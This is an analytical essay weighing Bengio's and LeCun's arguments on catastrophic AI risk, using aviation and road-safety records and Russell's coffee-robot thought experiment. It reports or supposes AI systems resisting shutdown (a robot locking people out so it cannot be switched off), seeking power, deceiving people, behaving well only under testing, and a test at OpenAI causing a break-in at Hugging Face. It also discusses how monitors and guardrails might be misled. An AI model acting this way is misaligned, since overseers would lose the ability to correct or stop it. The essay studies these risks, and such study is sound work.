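The recovery of sei whales shows how a weaker species can benefit when a stronger one changes its goals. Whalers killed hundreds of thousands of sei whales in the twentieth century, most of them between the 1950s and the 1970s, when better technology made it easier to hunt far offshore. Most of the hunting then stopped. *Sei whale rebounds, once-extinct-in-the-wild Arabian oryx edges towards recovery* (Nitnaware, 2026) reports an IUCN estimate that the number of mature sei whales has since risen from about 15,000 to about 45,000. The Arabian oryx, a desert antelope that hunters had wiped out in the wild by the 1970s, now has more than 1,200 mature wild animals. Humans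 were as intelligent as before but wanted something different, which supports Bengio's second claim that the goals of the stronger party are decisive. The example is less reassuring about control, since the whales had no influence over the decision and may still number 50 to 70 per cent fewer than in 1956.

The other hominids are the cases most like our own, but they are poor evidence. Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after modern humans spread into their territory. Researchers disagree about how much competition, climate and interbreeding each contributed, and it is not clear that Neanderthals were the less intelligent species.

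### A formula for the risk

At the start of the FAQ, Bengio suggested a way to estimate the risk that does not use the species comparison at all. He asked readers for four probabilities, each on the assumption that society makes no relevant change to regulation:

- PA is the probability that within ten years people will know how to build superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company could afford.
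- PB is the probability, given A, that someone will intentionally instruct such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- PC is the probability, given A, that someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example by giving it a strong goal of self-preservation.
- PD is the probability, given A and at least one of B and C, that existing defences will protect us.

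The risk of catastrophe is then approximately

PA × (1 − (1 − PB)(1 − PC)) × (1 − PD).

The product (1 − PB)(1 − PC) is the chance that neither B nor C happens, so subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that at least one does. Suppose, for illustration, that the four probabilities are 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8. The chance that neither B nor C happens is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the chance of at least one is 0.7. The defences fail with probability 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The risk is therefore 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.2, or 7 per cent.

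This calculation is correct only if B and C are independent once A has happened. They probably are not, since both are more likely in a world where anyone can download superhuman AI. With the same numbers, the risk would be 5 per cent if C happened only when B did, and 9 per cent if the two never happened together. The assumption matters much less than the value of PD, since lowering PD from 0.8 to 0.5 raises the risk to 17.5 per cent.

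Bengio noted that cutting the number of people with access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the risk by almost as much. If everyone with access were equally likely to cause a catastrophe and acted independently, the risk in the example would fall from 7 per cent to about 0.012 per cent, nearly 600 times lower. Restricting access would help much less if the misalignment came from a fault in training, because every copy would have the same fault.

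The formula does not settle the argument between the two comparisons, because readers must still choose a value for PD. Those thinking of gorillas will choose a low value, and those thinking of aircraft a high one. The second group could also object that PD covers only existing defences, which people would presumably improve as AI improved. Bengio had a separate reply to those who wanted to wait before writing safety rules for AI, as the Wright brothers' generation had done with aircraft.

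### AI without goals of its own

Bengio's claims apply only to AI that pursues goals. He had already set out the alternative he described to Mannie, a goal-free AI scientist, in *AI Scientists*, a post he first published on 7 May 2023 and later revised. He modelled the system on a theoretical physicist who reads everything and never does an experiment. It would produce theories for people to use in fields such as medicine or climate science.

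The method is Bayesian inference, which keeps every theory that fits the data and gives each one a probability. Simple theories that explain the data well get the highest probabilities. There are far too many theories to do the calculation exactly, so Bengio wanted to train a large neural network to approximate it. A separate network would answer questions by averaging the theories' predictions, weighted by their probabilities.

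An AI system might have two theories about a new pesticide, one with a 95 per cent probability that implies the pesticide is harmless and one with a 5 per cent probability that implies it would poison rivers. A system that relied on the likelier theory would call the pesticide safe, whereas Bengio's would report a 5 per cent chance of serious harm. He suggested using such estimates to check other AI systems' actions and block any whose chance of major harm exceeded a tiny threshold chosen by people.

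Bengio described this as a quantitative safety guarantee, but it would be only as good as the network's estimates. He argued that the estimates would approach the correct answers as networks grew and trained for longer, but people could not tell from this how far off a particular network is. They would also have to explain to the system what counts as major harm, so part of the alignment problem would remain, though perhaps an easier part than giving a machine the right goals.

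Someone could also turn a system without goals into one that has them. Bengio admitted in the FAQ that it would not be hard to write a program that asks such a system how to achieve a goal and then carries out the answers. Auto-GPT, an early AI agent, already did this with ChatGPT. Competition, which Bengio also raised, makes the problem worse because a company whose AI can act will often have an advantage over one whose AI only gives advice. Bengio saw this as mainly a political problem, and in 2023 he favoured banning powerful autonomous AI unless its makers could prove it safe.

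By 2025 he was calling the design Scientist AI and placing more emphasis on using it as a check on other systems. In an April talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025), he proposed it as a monitor and guardrail for AI agents, which companies were by then building in earnest. The abstract of the IVADO lecture *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* cites experiments in which agents had deceived people or pursued goals that nobody gave them, such as self-preservation. In June 2025 he launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the design. He was still promoting it in May 2026, when he said in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (2026) that even a 1 per cent chance of a very bad outcome was unacceptable and that researchers should try several approaches.

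This kind of guardrail could catch a harmful subgoal or an attempt at reward tampering before the agent acted, provided the agent could not mislead it. It would not help against someone who built an agent without a guardrail, including the person who wants to destroy humanity.

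## LeCun's comparison with aircraft and cars

LeCun gave his fullest account of the engineering comparison in the weeks around the Munk Debate. At Meta's press event in Paris on 13 June 2023, he said that superhuman AI was still many years away and that asking how to make it safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody had invented the turbojet yet, but it later became "incredibly reliable and safe", he said, according to Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*. He also said that AI would run in a data centre with an off switch, and added, "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it". Kahn, who was at the same event, heard him say that people were "not stupid enough" to give unlimited power to systems that nobody had thoroughly tested in sandboxes.

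Shortly before the debate, LeCun told Rudyard Griffiths, of the Canadian news site The Hub, that AI safety was "just another engineering problem". He said engineers would begin with systems much less intelligent than people, run them in settings where the systems could be turned off, and gradually make them smarter. In July, OpenAI announced a team that would try to solve the alignment of superintelligent AI within four years. LeCun replied on Twitter that nobody simply "solves" safety for turbojets, cars or rockets, and that reliability always comes from "continuous & iterative refinement".

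In a later interview with TIME, LeCun said nobody would have built the first transatlantic jet, put a thousand people in it and sent it across the ocean untested. He said airliners had needed "decades of fine tuning". TIME's editors inserted a note into his answer saying that this trial and error had killed thousands of passengers.

### Whether it is too early to start

LeCun used the turbojet to argue both that safety work is premature until a design exists and that it will succeed once one does. These claims need separate evidence, because someone could agree that it is too early to start and still expect the work to fail. The turbojet seems to support both only because we already know that turbojets were made safe.

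LeCun's choice of 1930 is awkward because Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force officer, applied for a patent on a turbojet that January, although no such engine ran until 1937. LeCun is still right that nobody could have worked out from Whittle's drawings which alloys and tests would make jets safe. But much of what makes flying safe does not depend on the engine. By 1930 the US government was already licensing pilots, certifying aircraft and investigating crashes, and Britain had had an official accident investigator since 1915. Governments set up these arrangements for propeller aircraft, without jets in mind, and later used them for jets.

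The imagined sceptic in Bengio's June 2023 FAQ makes a similar point, asking whether anyone could have written aircraft safety rules before the Wright brothers made the first powered aeroplane flight in 1903. Bengio answered that he "used to think exactly like this", when he expected superhuman AI in 20 to 100 years. After ChatGPT and GPT-4, he cut his estimate to between 5 and 20 years, and he wrote that AI, with over 100 million users, was "well past the Wright brothers stage". He granted that it is hard to regulate something that does not exist, but argued that monitoring, audits and tests of what a system can do are useful for any dangerous technology, and that governments are slow to introduce them. His example was controls on biological agents that apply whatever the pathogen.

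This answer is good on rules and institutions but weaker on design, because LeCun did not accept that ChatGPT was an early version of superhuman AI. He told Griffiths that language models like it were "intrinsically unsafe" and would disappear within five years, replaced by systems that people could control better. If so, engineers may learn little from ChatGPT about the later design. The five years end in 2028, and at the end of 2026 the leading companies were still building their strongest systems on language models.

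LeCun's argument about timing also counts against his confidence. If nobody can say how to make AI safe until there is a design, nobody can be sure before then that the effort will succeed. He told Griffiths that he had a potential solution, objective-driven AI, but "we don't know if it works" because nobody had built it, and a minute later he said, "I have a solution. So I'm not worried."

### How jets became safe

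The first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, began carrying passengers in 1952. In January 1954 one broke up in the air near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline grounded its Comets while engineers modified them to address every cause they could think of, and resumed flights in March. Sixteen days later another broke up near Naples, killing 21.

Investigators at the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Farnborough then put a Comet fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside, as happens on every flight. After the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, the metal tore at the corner of an opening in the cabin wall. The cause was fatigue, in which cracks grow under repeated loads, each far too small to break the metal by itself.

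De Havilland had tested the Comet for fatigue, and its test section survived at least 16,000 cycles of pressure, but the two lost aircraft had made only about 1,290 and 900 flights. Before the fatigue test, engineers had put the same section under about twice the normal pressure, which stretched the metal slightly at the corners and made it more resistant to fatigue than the metal in the aircraft they sold. The Comet supports LeCun's claim that engineers learn from faults. It is weaker support for relying on tests before release, because de Havilland's careful test overestimated the aircraft's resistance to fatigue.

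Regulators later set a numerical standard for aircraft systems. A failure that would be catastrophic, usually meaning the loss of the aircraft and many deaths, must have a probability below about one in a billion per flight hour, and no single fault may cause it. They derived the number from the accident record. Airliners were having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the risk among them:

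10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹.

The world's commercial jets flew 78.3 million hours in 2025, according to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026). With that much flying each year, a failure exactly at the limit would happen about once in 13 years across the whole fleet. Testing cannot confirm a rate this low, so engineers calculate it from the measured failure rates of parts and the likelihood that their backups fail at the same time. Nobody knows how to do this calculation for a neural network, because its connections do not have separate functions or known failure rates.

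The standard also depends on what the manufacturer decides to call catastrophic. Boeing's 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, had flight-control software called MCAS that could push the nose down in response to a single sensor. Boeing had rated an unwanted activation as less than catastrophic because it assumed pilots would counter it within seconds, and the company left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the crash killed 189 people. In March 2019 the same failure led to the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which killed 157.

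Between the crashes, analysts at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that the MAX fleet might have 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. Regulators around the world grounded it only after the second crash. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

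### The aviation record

Despite these failures, flying has become much safer. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) divides jets into four generations. By the early 1980s, the oldest generation had a ten-year average of 2.45 fatal accidents per million flights. The newest, which began flying in 1988, now averages 0.04, about one-sixtieth of that rate. Airbus makes most of the newest jets, so it has an interest in crediting their technology. Airports, pilot training and air traffic control also improved over the same years. But some of the gains correspond to specific technical fixes. Crashes in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground fell by 87 per cent between the second generation and the third, which introduced better navigation displays and terrain warnings.

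For 2025 alone, Airbus reports 0.09 fatal accidents per million flights. That figure excludes the year's worst crash, in which an Air India Boeing 787 went down at Ahmedabad in June. Only one of the 242 people on board survived, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026), and 19 died on the ground. Airbus and Boeing both omit the crash because investigators had not yet established its cause, so Boeing's table still shows no 787 destroyed in an accident. Including the crash would raise Airbus's rate only to about 0.11.

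IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, includes the Air India crash and also counts turboprops, which are propeller aircraft with turbine engines. It reports 394 deaths on board in 2025, compared with an average of 198 a year in 2021–2025. A single large crash can double a year's deaths, so the longer trend is more informative. IATA counts one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, compared with one per 3.5 million in 2012–2016.

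TIME's editors understated the harm done during this learning. Boeing counts 645 fatal accidents since 1959, in which 30,434 people died on board and another 1,282 outside the aircraft. These figures leave out Soviet-built jets and the Comets lost in 1954. LeCun acknowledged in a Twitter post that getting AI safety slightly wrong might hurt some people, as cars and aeroplanes had, but wrote that it "will not wipe out humanity". The aviation record supports his claim that people might be hurt, but it is not evidence that humanity would survive, because no aircraft could have wiped out humanity, however badly designed.

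### Road deaths before and after federal law

Cars have a longer and worse safety record than aircraft. In September 1966 the United States passed laws that let the federal government set safety standards for cars and support state road-safety programmes. The table gives deaths per 100 million miles driven, from the Federal Highway Administration's annual series, *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026).

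| Year | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1923 | 17,870 | 21.02 |
| 1961 | 36,285 | 4.92 |
| 1966 | 50,894 | 5.50 |
| 1979 | 51,093 | 3.34 |
| 2009 | 33,883 | 1.15 |
| 2014 | 32,744 | 1.08 |
| 2021 | 43,230 | 1.38 |
| 2024 | 39,254 | 1.19 |

The rate fell by 74 per cent in the 43 years before the laws and by 79 per cent in the 43 years after them. Roads were therefore becoming safer at nearly the same pace without federal standards, which supports LeCun's view that refinement is a normal part of engineering. However, progress had stopped by the early 1960s. The rate rose by 12 per cent between 1961 and 1966, then fell in each of the next eight years and continued to fall after that.

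*Highway Safety 1979*, a report on activities under the 1966 Highway Safety Act, credits federal standards and programmes with all of the 39 per cent fall in the death rate since 1966. That overstates their effect, given the earlier trend. The largest one-year drop of the period came in 1974, when petrol was scarce and drivers slowed because of a new national speed limit that Congress had passed to save fuel. But if the rate had stayed at its 1966 level, the distance Americans drove in 2024 would have meant about 181,000 deaths instead of 39,254.

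Refinement can also stall for years. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Highway Traffic Safety Policies* (2016) warned that progress had stalled by some measures, even though the death rate was at a record low. The rate then rose, but it has since fallen again. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026), from the federal road-safety agency NHTSA, puts it at 1.10 for 2025 and 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026. Crashes still killed about 36,600 people in 2025. People call cars safe because they accept these deaths in return for being able to drive, but they could not make the same trade-off with a technology that might kill everyone.

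### What iterative refinement needs

Engineers could make aircraft safe largely because the faults became obvious. When a Comet broke up near Elba, for example, investigators raised much of the wreckage from the seabed. Many AI faults are obvious too, such as a chatbot inventing a court case. Others may not be, because a system can give wrong answers that its users cannot check, and a capable one might behave well only while people are testing it.

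The damage from aircraft failures was also limited. Every Comet had the same weakness, but they did not all break up on the same day, and regulators could ground nearly 400 MAX aircraft after two had crashed. The deadliest accident in aviation, the collision of two jumbo jets at Tenerife in 1977, killed 583 people. The fuselage tested at Farnborough burst inside its tank and hurt nobody. By contrast, a test at OpenAI did damage in July 2026 when it led to a break-in at Hugging Face.

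LeCun's best reply is his plan to start with weak systems, which can do only limited harm when they fail. This plan works well for faults that weak and strong systems share. But observing a system that is too weak to escape human control does not reveal whether it would escape if it could. Bengio's main worry was that a new method would produce a sudden large jump in intelligence. "There is always a first time for things like this," he wrote, and the people running the new system would have something like dynamite in their hands. He agreed that society would have a chance to adapt if intelligence grew slowly enough. The two men therefore disagree partly about how fast AI's intelligence will grow, which the history of turbojets does not settle. At the Munk Debate, Tegmark raised a related objection about the power of the technology.

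Aviation also had a huge number of trials. Boeing counts 998 million jet departures since 1959. Measuring a small risk takes many trials. If the chance of a fatal accident on each flight is *p*, the chance of *N* flights without one is about e^(−*pN*), which falls to 5 per cent when *pN* is 3. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate was below 0.09 per million flights, airlines would need about 33 million flights in a row without a fatal accident, or nearly a year of world traffic. AI has even more trials for everyday faults, since people use chatbots constantly, but there could be no second trial after a failure that ended human control.

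Outside investigators made sure that airlines learned from each other's accidents. Aviation does this less well than its reputation suggests. IATA found that governments had completed only 63 per cent of the reports due on accidents from 2019 to 2023 as international rules require. Africa had the lowest share, 19 per cent, and the highest accident rate in 2025. But report completion and accident rates are only loosely related, as the former Soviet region completed the most reports and had the second-highest accident rate. AI developers could also use outside investigators if they chose to, or if governments made them.

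Finally, the parts of an aircraft do not respond to the people inspecting them. A turbine blade has no goal that a repair could threaten. MCAS had a goal only in the sense that a thermostat does, since it pushed the nose down and did so again after the pilots had pulled it back up. That was enough to kill 346 people, even though MCAS could not plan, learn or conceal anything. Once investigators understood it, Boeing could rewrite it without resistance from the software. A superhuman AI with goals of its own might have a reason to prevent such a repair, and there is no evidence from aviation about how engineers would cope with that.

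### Deciding not to build

LeCun told Griffiths that people might give up AI if they could not make it safe, although he expected engineers to find a way to do so. He gave the example of nuclear-powered cars and rockets, including a US government project called Orion, which people seriously considered in the 1950s but gave up as too dangerous.

Nuclear cars and Project Orion were easy to give up. Ford showed a scale model of a nuclear car in 1958, but nobody had a reactor small and light enough to power a car once it was adequately shielded. Orion, a plan to propel a spacecraft by exploding nuclear bombs behind it, ended in 1965, two years after a treaty between rival governments banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space. By then, neither NASA nor the military wanted it enough to keep funding it. The danger mattered, but so did the treaty and the lack of a customer. AI companies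 have many customers, and no similar treaty restricts them.

The British airship R101 is a better example for LeCun. It crashed in France in October 1930, the year he chose for his turbojet example, on its first voyage to India, killing 48 people. Britain gave up building airships, but only after the crash. The air minister, who died on board, had wanted the flight to leave on schedule, and officials issued the airship's certificate just before departure.

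LeCun also told Griffiths that if machines are dangerous, "people will not want them". Leaded petrol is a counterexample from the car industry. Workers making the additive died of lead poisoning in 1924, a year after it went on sale, but drivers kept buying it because it made engines run better and most of the harm fell on other people. The last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021. The same objection applies to language models, which LeCun called intrinsically unsafe while companies were selling them to millions of people. He could answer that the models were too weak to be an existential risk, but his argument would then depend on people noticing when that changed.

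Bengio's FAQ quotes LeCun's line about not building unsafe AI almost word for word. Bengio replied that people can be greedy, malicious or simply wrong, and may not realise that something is unsafe. He cited the first atomic bomb test, in July 1945, which went ahead although some physicists had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. This example is weaker than it sounds, because their earlier calculations had made such a disaster look all but impossible. It does show that people in a war will accept a risk they can assess only by calculation, but no war depended on Orion. Bengio's general reply is strong, because LeCun's argument requires every capable developer to recognise the danger and stop, and a single developer who didn't might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

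LeCun wrote that, at worst, people would fail to make AI safe and would not deploy it. In a comment on *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation*, a blog post about LeCun's 2023 exchange with the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, one reader pointed out that expecting people to notice a danger and stop in time is different from believing that no danger exists. The reader added that someone who expects people to stop in time has good reason to support ways of measuring the danger and institutions that can slow development.

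### The off switch

Bengio granted that it "would be great" if people could simply unplug a dangerous AI, but he listed reasons why they might fail. The system's power might grow too fast or without anyone noticing, it might copy itself to other computers, or people might depend on it so heavily that they resisted turning it off. The system might also resist being turned off if survival were one of its goals.

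An off switch is useful only to people who recognise the problem in time and can manage without the machine. The 737 MAX had two cockpit switches that cut the power to the motor MCAS used to push the nose down. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, used the switches and landed safely. The next day's crew did not use them. The pilots in the Ethiopian Airlines crash did, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the controls by hand, and they apparently turned the power back on.

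LeCun's data centre is in one way easier to shut down safely than an aircraft in flight, because cutting its power does not cause a crash. A very large system would also need a lot of hardware, which limits where a copy could run. Bengio's list therefore gives reasons why LeCun cannot rely on unplugging a system, but does not show that unplugging would fail. Two of those reasons, growing dependence on the system and slowness to notice a danger, apply even to a machine that would never resist.

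## LeCun's case that machines need no wish to dominate

LeCun also answered the species comparison by denying that intelligence brings a wish for control. Shortly before the Munk Debate, he told Griffiths that humans dominate and submit to one another because evolution made them a social species with a hierarchy, as it did baboons and chimpanzees. He said that orangutans "don't have any desire to dominate anybody" and that people would build machines without that desire. He thought that even among humans the smartest are generally not the ones who want to lead, and that international politics offered many examples.

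LeCun had been making this argument for years. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador published an essay in *Scientific American*, "Don't Fear the Terminator". They wrote that people overestimate the threat of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate, and that intelligence does not produce this drive "any more than horns do". LeCun posted the essay on Facebook, where Stuart Russell, Bengio and others joined him and Zador in a long argument. A reader later transcribed the thread as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019).

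### Baboons, chimpanzees and orangutans

Male chimpanzees compete for rank, often with the help of allies, and in many baboon troops females inherit their mothers' rank. Orangutans live mostly alone or with their young, probably because the fruit they eat is too scattered to feed a large group. They do about as well as chimpanzees on many laboratory problems, so LeCun is right that an ape can be clever without living in a hierarchy.

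LeCun is wrong that orangutans have no desire to dominate anybody. Fully developed males threaten and chase one another, and their fights over females can cause serious wounds. These males have large cheek pads and make calls that carry about a kilometre through the forest. Some adult males go years without growing cheek pads, and one explanation is that a dominant male nearby holds back their development.

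The evidence on humans is mixed. Psychologists who pooled about 150 samples in 2004 found a weak positive correlation of 0.27 between intelligence and leadership, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. This does not contradict LeCun, because the finding concerns who leads and how well, not who wants to lead.

Orangutans are also an awkward example for LeCun. As with the gorillas in Russell's example, people are driving them towards extinction without any wish to dominate them, mostly by clearing their forests for crops.

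### How an objective-driven machine would choose its actions

LeCun's claim that machines will have only the drives their builders give them depends on how people build them. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, described the design he had in mind, which he later called objective-driven AI. The machine would have a *world model*, a neural network that predicts what will happen next, and a *cost module*, which gives each predicted situation a number. Low numbers are good. It would choose its actions in six steps:

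1. A perception module estimates the present state of the world, *s*[0].
2. Another module, the actor, proposes a sequence of actions, *a*[0], *a*[1] and so on.
3. The world model predicts the state that each action would lead to, *s*[*t*+1] = Pred(*s*[*t*], *a*[*t*]).
4. The cost module scores every predicted state and adds up the scores.
5. The actor adjusts the actions to lower the total, and repeats steps 3 to 5 until it has a cheap plan.
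6. The machine carries out the first action or the first few, looks at the world again and starts over.

Engineers have used this procedure, model-predictive control, for decades. They usually write the prediction equations by hand, whereas LeCun's machine would learn to predict, mostly by watching. He proposed that it predict an abstract summary of the future instead of every detail, so it might predict that a dropped cup will break but not where each piece will land. He called this design the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA.

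The cost module has two parts. The *intrinsic cost* contains the machine's basic drives, which the builders write and training cannot change. LeCun wrote that this part must be immutable to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". The *critic* learns to estimate future intrinsic costs, so the machine does not have to simulate the distant future every time it plans.

In *Objective-Driven AI* (2023), the slides for a talk at MIT a month after the Munk Debate, LeCun divided the machine's objectives into two kinds. A task objective measures how far the machine is from its goal, and guardrail objectives are fixed terms that "ensure safety". The guardrails apply to every state along the planned path, including the final one, and at every level of the plan. A machine planning a trip from New York to Paris would have to satisfy them both in choosing an airport and in walking down to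 the street for a taxi.

### A robot carrying tea

Suppose a household robot has to carry hot tea from the kitchen to the living room while a toddler plays in the hallway. Its task cost is one point per second. A guardrail adds 1,000 points if hot liquid comes within a metre of a child. The actor finds three plans.

| Plan | Time cost | Guardrail cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go through the hallway at once | 20 | 1,000 | 1,020 |
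| Go round through the dining room | 35 | 0 | 35 |
| Wait for the toddler to leave the hallway | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The robot goes through the dining room. If the toddler wanders in there too, the robot updates its predictions the next time it looks and makes a new plan. This doesn't require a rule about dining rooms. LeCun argued that an objective is therefore easier to engineer than a list of behaviours and more likely to work in unexpected conditions.

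However, the protection depends on the size of the guardrail penalty. If it were 10 instead of 1,000, the hallway plan would total 30 and the robot would carry hot tea past the child. A guardrail that is one term in a sum holds only if no gain on the task outweighs its penalty. A builder could instead forbid such plans outright, but then the robot would need another rule for cases where every plan breaks a guardrail.

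The guardrail also applies to the predicted living room rather than the real one, so if the camera misses a child behind the sofa, the predicted guardrail cost is zero. LeCun's 2023 slides list planning with inaccurate world models among the problems still to solve.

Two other features of the 2022 design weaken the guarantee. First, the machine would turn well-practised plans into habits, through a faster network that picks an action without using the world model or the cost module. Habits learned from safe plans would probably be safe in familiar conditions, but no guardrail would check them when the machine acted. Second, a module called the configurator would set the weight of each intrinsic cost to suit the task. LeCun called it the "most mysterious" part of his proposal and did not specify how it would break a task into subgoals. If it could set the weight of a safety term to zero, that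 term would have no effect, even though the term itself was immutable.

### Russell's coffee robot

Suppose the robot's world model predicts a 5 per cent chance of someone switching it off on the way, and failing to deliver the tea adds 200 points to its cost. The dining-room plan then has an expected cost of 35 + 0.05 × 200 = 45. Spending five seconds locking the door behind it, so that nobody could reach the switch, would lower the expected cost to 40. The robot would therefore lock people out of the room, although none of its costs relates to dominance or survival.

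Russell had made this argument in the 2019 thread with the example of a robot fetching coffee. He described it as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model that lists the possible situations, the actions available, the chance of each result and the rewards. The robot is rewarded only for fetching the coffee. A human might switch it off, with probability *p*, but it has a button that switches off the human. Its chance of fetching the coffee is 1 − *p* if it doesn't press the button and 1 if it does, so pressing the button is better however small *p* is. Russell wrote that the robot needs no hatred or desire for power, only "the desire to fetch the coffee successfully".

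If the robot gets a reward *R* for the coffee and a penalty *c* for pressing the button, it should press the button whenever *pR* is greater than *c*. In Russell's example *c* is zero. LeCun's main reply was that only someone "unbelievably stupid" would leave it at zero in a superintelligent machine. A simple safeguard term in the objective would make *c* large, and he compared omitting it to building cars without brakes. Zador added that the risk of retaliation also raises *c* for a robot that attacks people and is not all-powerful.

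Russell's example refutes the dominance argument if LeCun meant it to rule out machines that seek control. It does not show that real machines would seek control, because that depends on what else their builders put in the objective. In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner criticizes both sides for missing this. He argues that they should have debated how probable it is, given the objectives people are likely to choose, that seeking power would be a machine's best strategy or one it would learn in training. Turner and colleagues have also proved that in many decision problems, keeping options open is optimal for most possible objectives, and that usually includes staying switched on. However, builders do not choose objectives at random, and trained machines do not always find the optimal strategy.

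LeCun also argued that the robot has no reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee, so its owner can then turn it off. This argument works for a single errand but not for an ongoing task, such as keeping a house clean or running a company. He further argued that people could build a second machine solely to neutralise a rogue one, and that it would win because specialised machines beat general ones. In his 2023 slides he called this "the Good Guys' AI police".

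LeCun also argued that instrumental subgoals are much weaker than built-in drives, since otherwise orangutans would try to dominate. But an animal that forages alone for scattered fruit gains little by dominating others. If orangutans sought dominance only as a means to other ends, they would generally not bother, but males would fight over females, as they do. Orangutan behaviour therefore fits Russell's account at least as well as LeCun's.

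The two men then argued about whether people could write good enough objectives. LeCun mentioned that Facebook, where he worked, had stopped maximising clicks years earlier. Russell replied that this proved his point, because a company had given a very powerful system the wrong objective. LeCun saw the episode as ordinary, because people notice bad effects and change the incentives, as they have always done with laws. He expected machines to be easier to correct than people, since engineers can change a machine's objectives directly. He wrote that there would be mistakes, as when early jetliners lost their wings.

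This argument applies the engineering comparison to goals, and it has the same weakness as LeCun's turbojet comparison. A machine that plans to minimise its current cost function would normally give a poor score to a future in which engineers have replaced that function, because the machine would then be pursuing a different goal. Its builders could add a term that rewards accepting correction, but they would have to get that term right before they needed it.

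Bengio mediated, and in 2019 his views were closer to LeCun's than they are now. He thought it reasonable to expect that people would learn to handle misaligned objectives, though he was not sure. He suggested that perhaps LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9 per cent probability of success and Russell was not, because of what was at stake.

### Byrnes on the missing cost function

By 2023 LeCun had published a design, so critics could examine his safeguards more closely. Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on aligning brain-like AI, did so in May in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). He accepted that the design might lead to powerful AI, but he objected that nobody knew what to put in the intrinsic cost to make such a machine obedient or kind, and that LeCun's few suggestions would probably do the opposite.

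LeCun had suggested giving machines drives resembling hunger, pain and curiosity. According to a *Vanity Fair* article that he quoted in the 2019 thread, he had earlier told the BBC that robots would not have human drives such as hunger and self-preservation. In the 2022 paper, hunger meant a low battery, which is harmless in a robot vacuum cleaner that drives back to its charger. Byrnes worried about a machine that could also reason that people might not recharge it. Such a machine would have reason to secure its own power supply, perhaps by charming its owners or by making their permission unnecessary. He argued that removing hunger from the list would not solve the problem, because useful goals such as designing a better solar cell also give a machine reasons to seek control.

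LeCun also suggested social drives, such as finding people's praise rewarding and their pain unpleasant. He didn't explain how to program them, so Byrnes guessed at a method. Workers would watch video from the robot's cameras and score it from 1 to 10 on whether nearby people were happy, in pain or praising the robot. Engineers would train a network to predict these scores, freeze it and install it in the intrinsic cost module.

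Byrnes argued that in a machine built this way, the frozen network would have learned from ordinary scenes, while the planner would search all kinds of plans for the best score. If the network gave some strange scene far too good a score, the search would tend to find it. For example, the machine might score very well by strapping people to beds and giving them heroin, since they would be blissful and full of praise, though Byrnes did not claim that it would do exactly this. The critic has the same weakness, because it must estimate the cost of plans unlike anything it has seen. In the tea example, a misjudged plan matters only if the robot considers it, but a more intelligent planner considers more plans and so finds more of the misjudged ones.

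One reader replied that the intrinsic cost would probably receive the world model's summary of a scene rather than raw video, and that this summary might already separate a happy person from a drugged one. Byrnes agreed that this could help with the first problem, but people would then have to label summaries they could not read. The world model would also keep changing as it learned, while the intrinsic cost stayed fixed, so the same summary might come to mean something else. Another reply, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), proposed changes to the architecture to deal with such problems.

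LeCun's public answer to such worries was general. In the MIT slides, from two months later, he repeated his proposal for trial and error in sandboxes. He also listed learning the cost modules from observed behaviour among the "problems to solve". That would be one way to supply what Byrnes said was missing.

Byrnes used the species comparison to argue against this order of work. He wrote that if someone proposed to bioengineer a new intelligent species and gave only a few sentences to making it care about people, nobody would treat that problem as a detail to fill in later. LeCun could answer that engineers can test and discard early versions of a program far more easily than a species, but they would still need to know what to test for.

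After the Munk Debate, Byrnes (2023) wrote in *Munk AI debate* that he and LeCun probably disagreed mainly because LeCun believed he knew in outline how to make a subservient machine as intelligent as a person. Several of LeCun's other arguments depend on that belief. For example, people cannot rely on good AI to police bad AI if nobody knows how to build good AI.

### The forecast about language models

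When LeCun told Griffiths that language models were intrinsically unsafe and would be gone within five years, he was also conceding that anyone who believed larger versions would reach human-level intelligence had good reason to worry, though he did not believe it himself. His comparison with turbojets was therefore about objective-driven AI, which nobody had built, and it offered no assurance about the systems that companies were selling.

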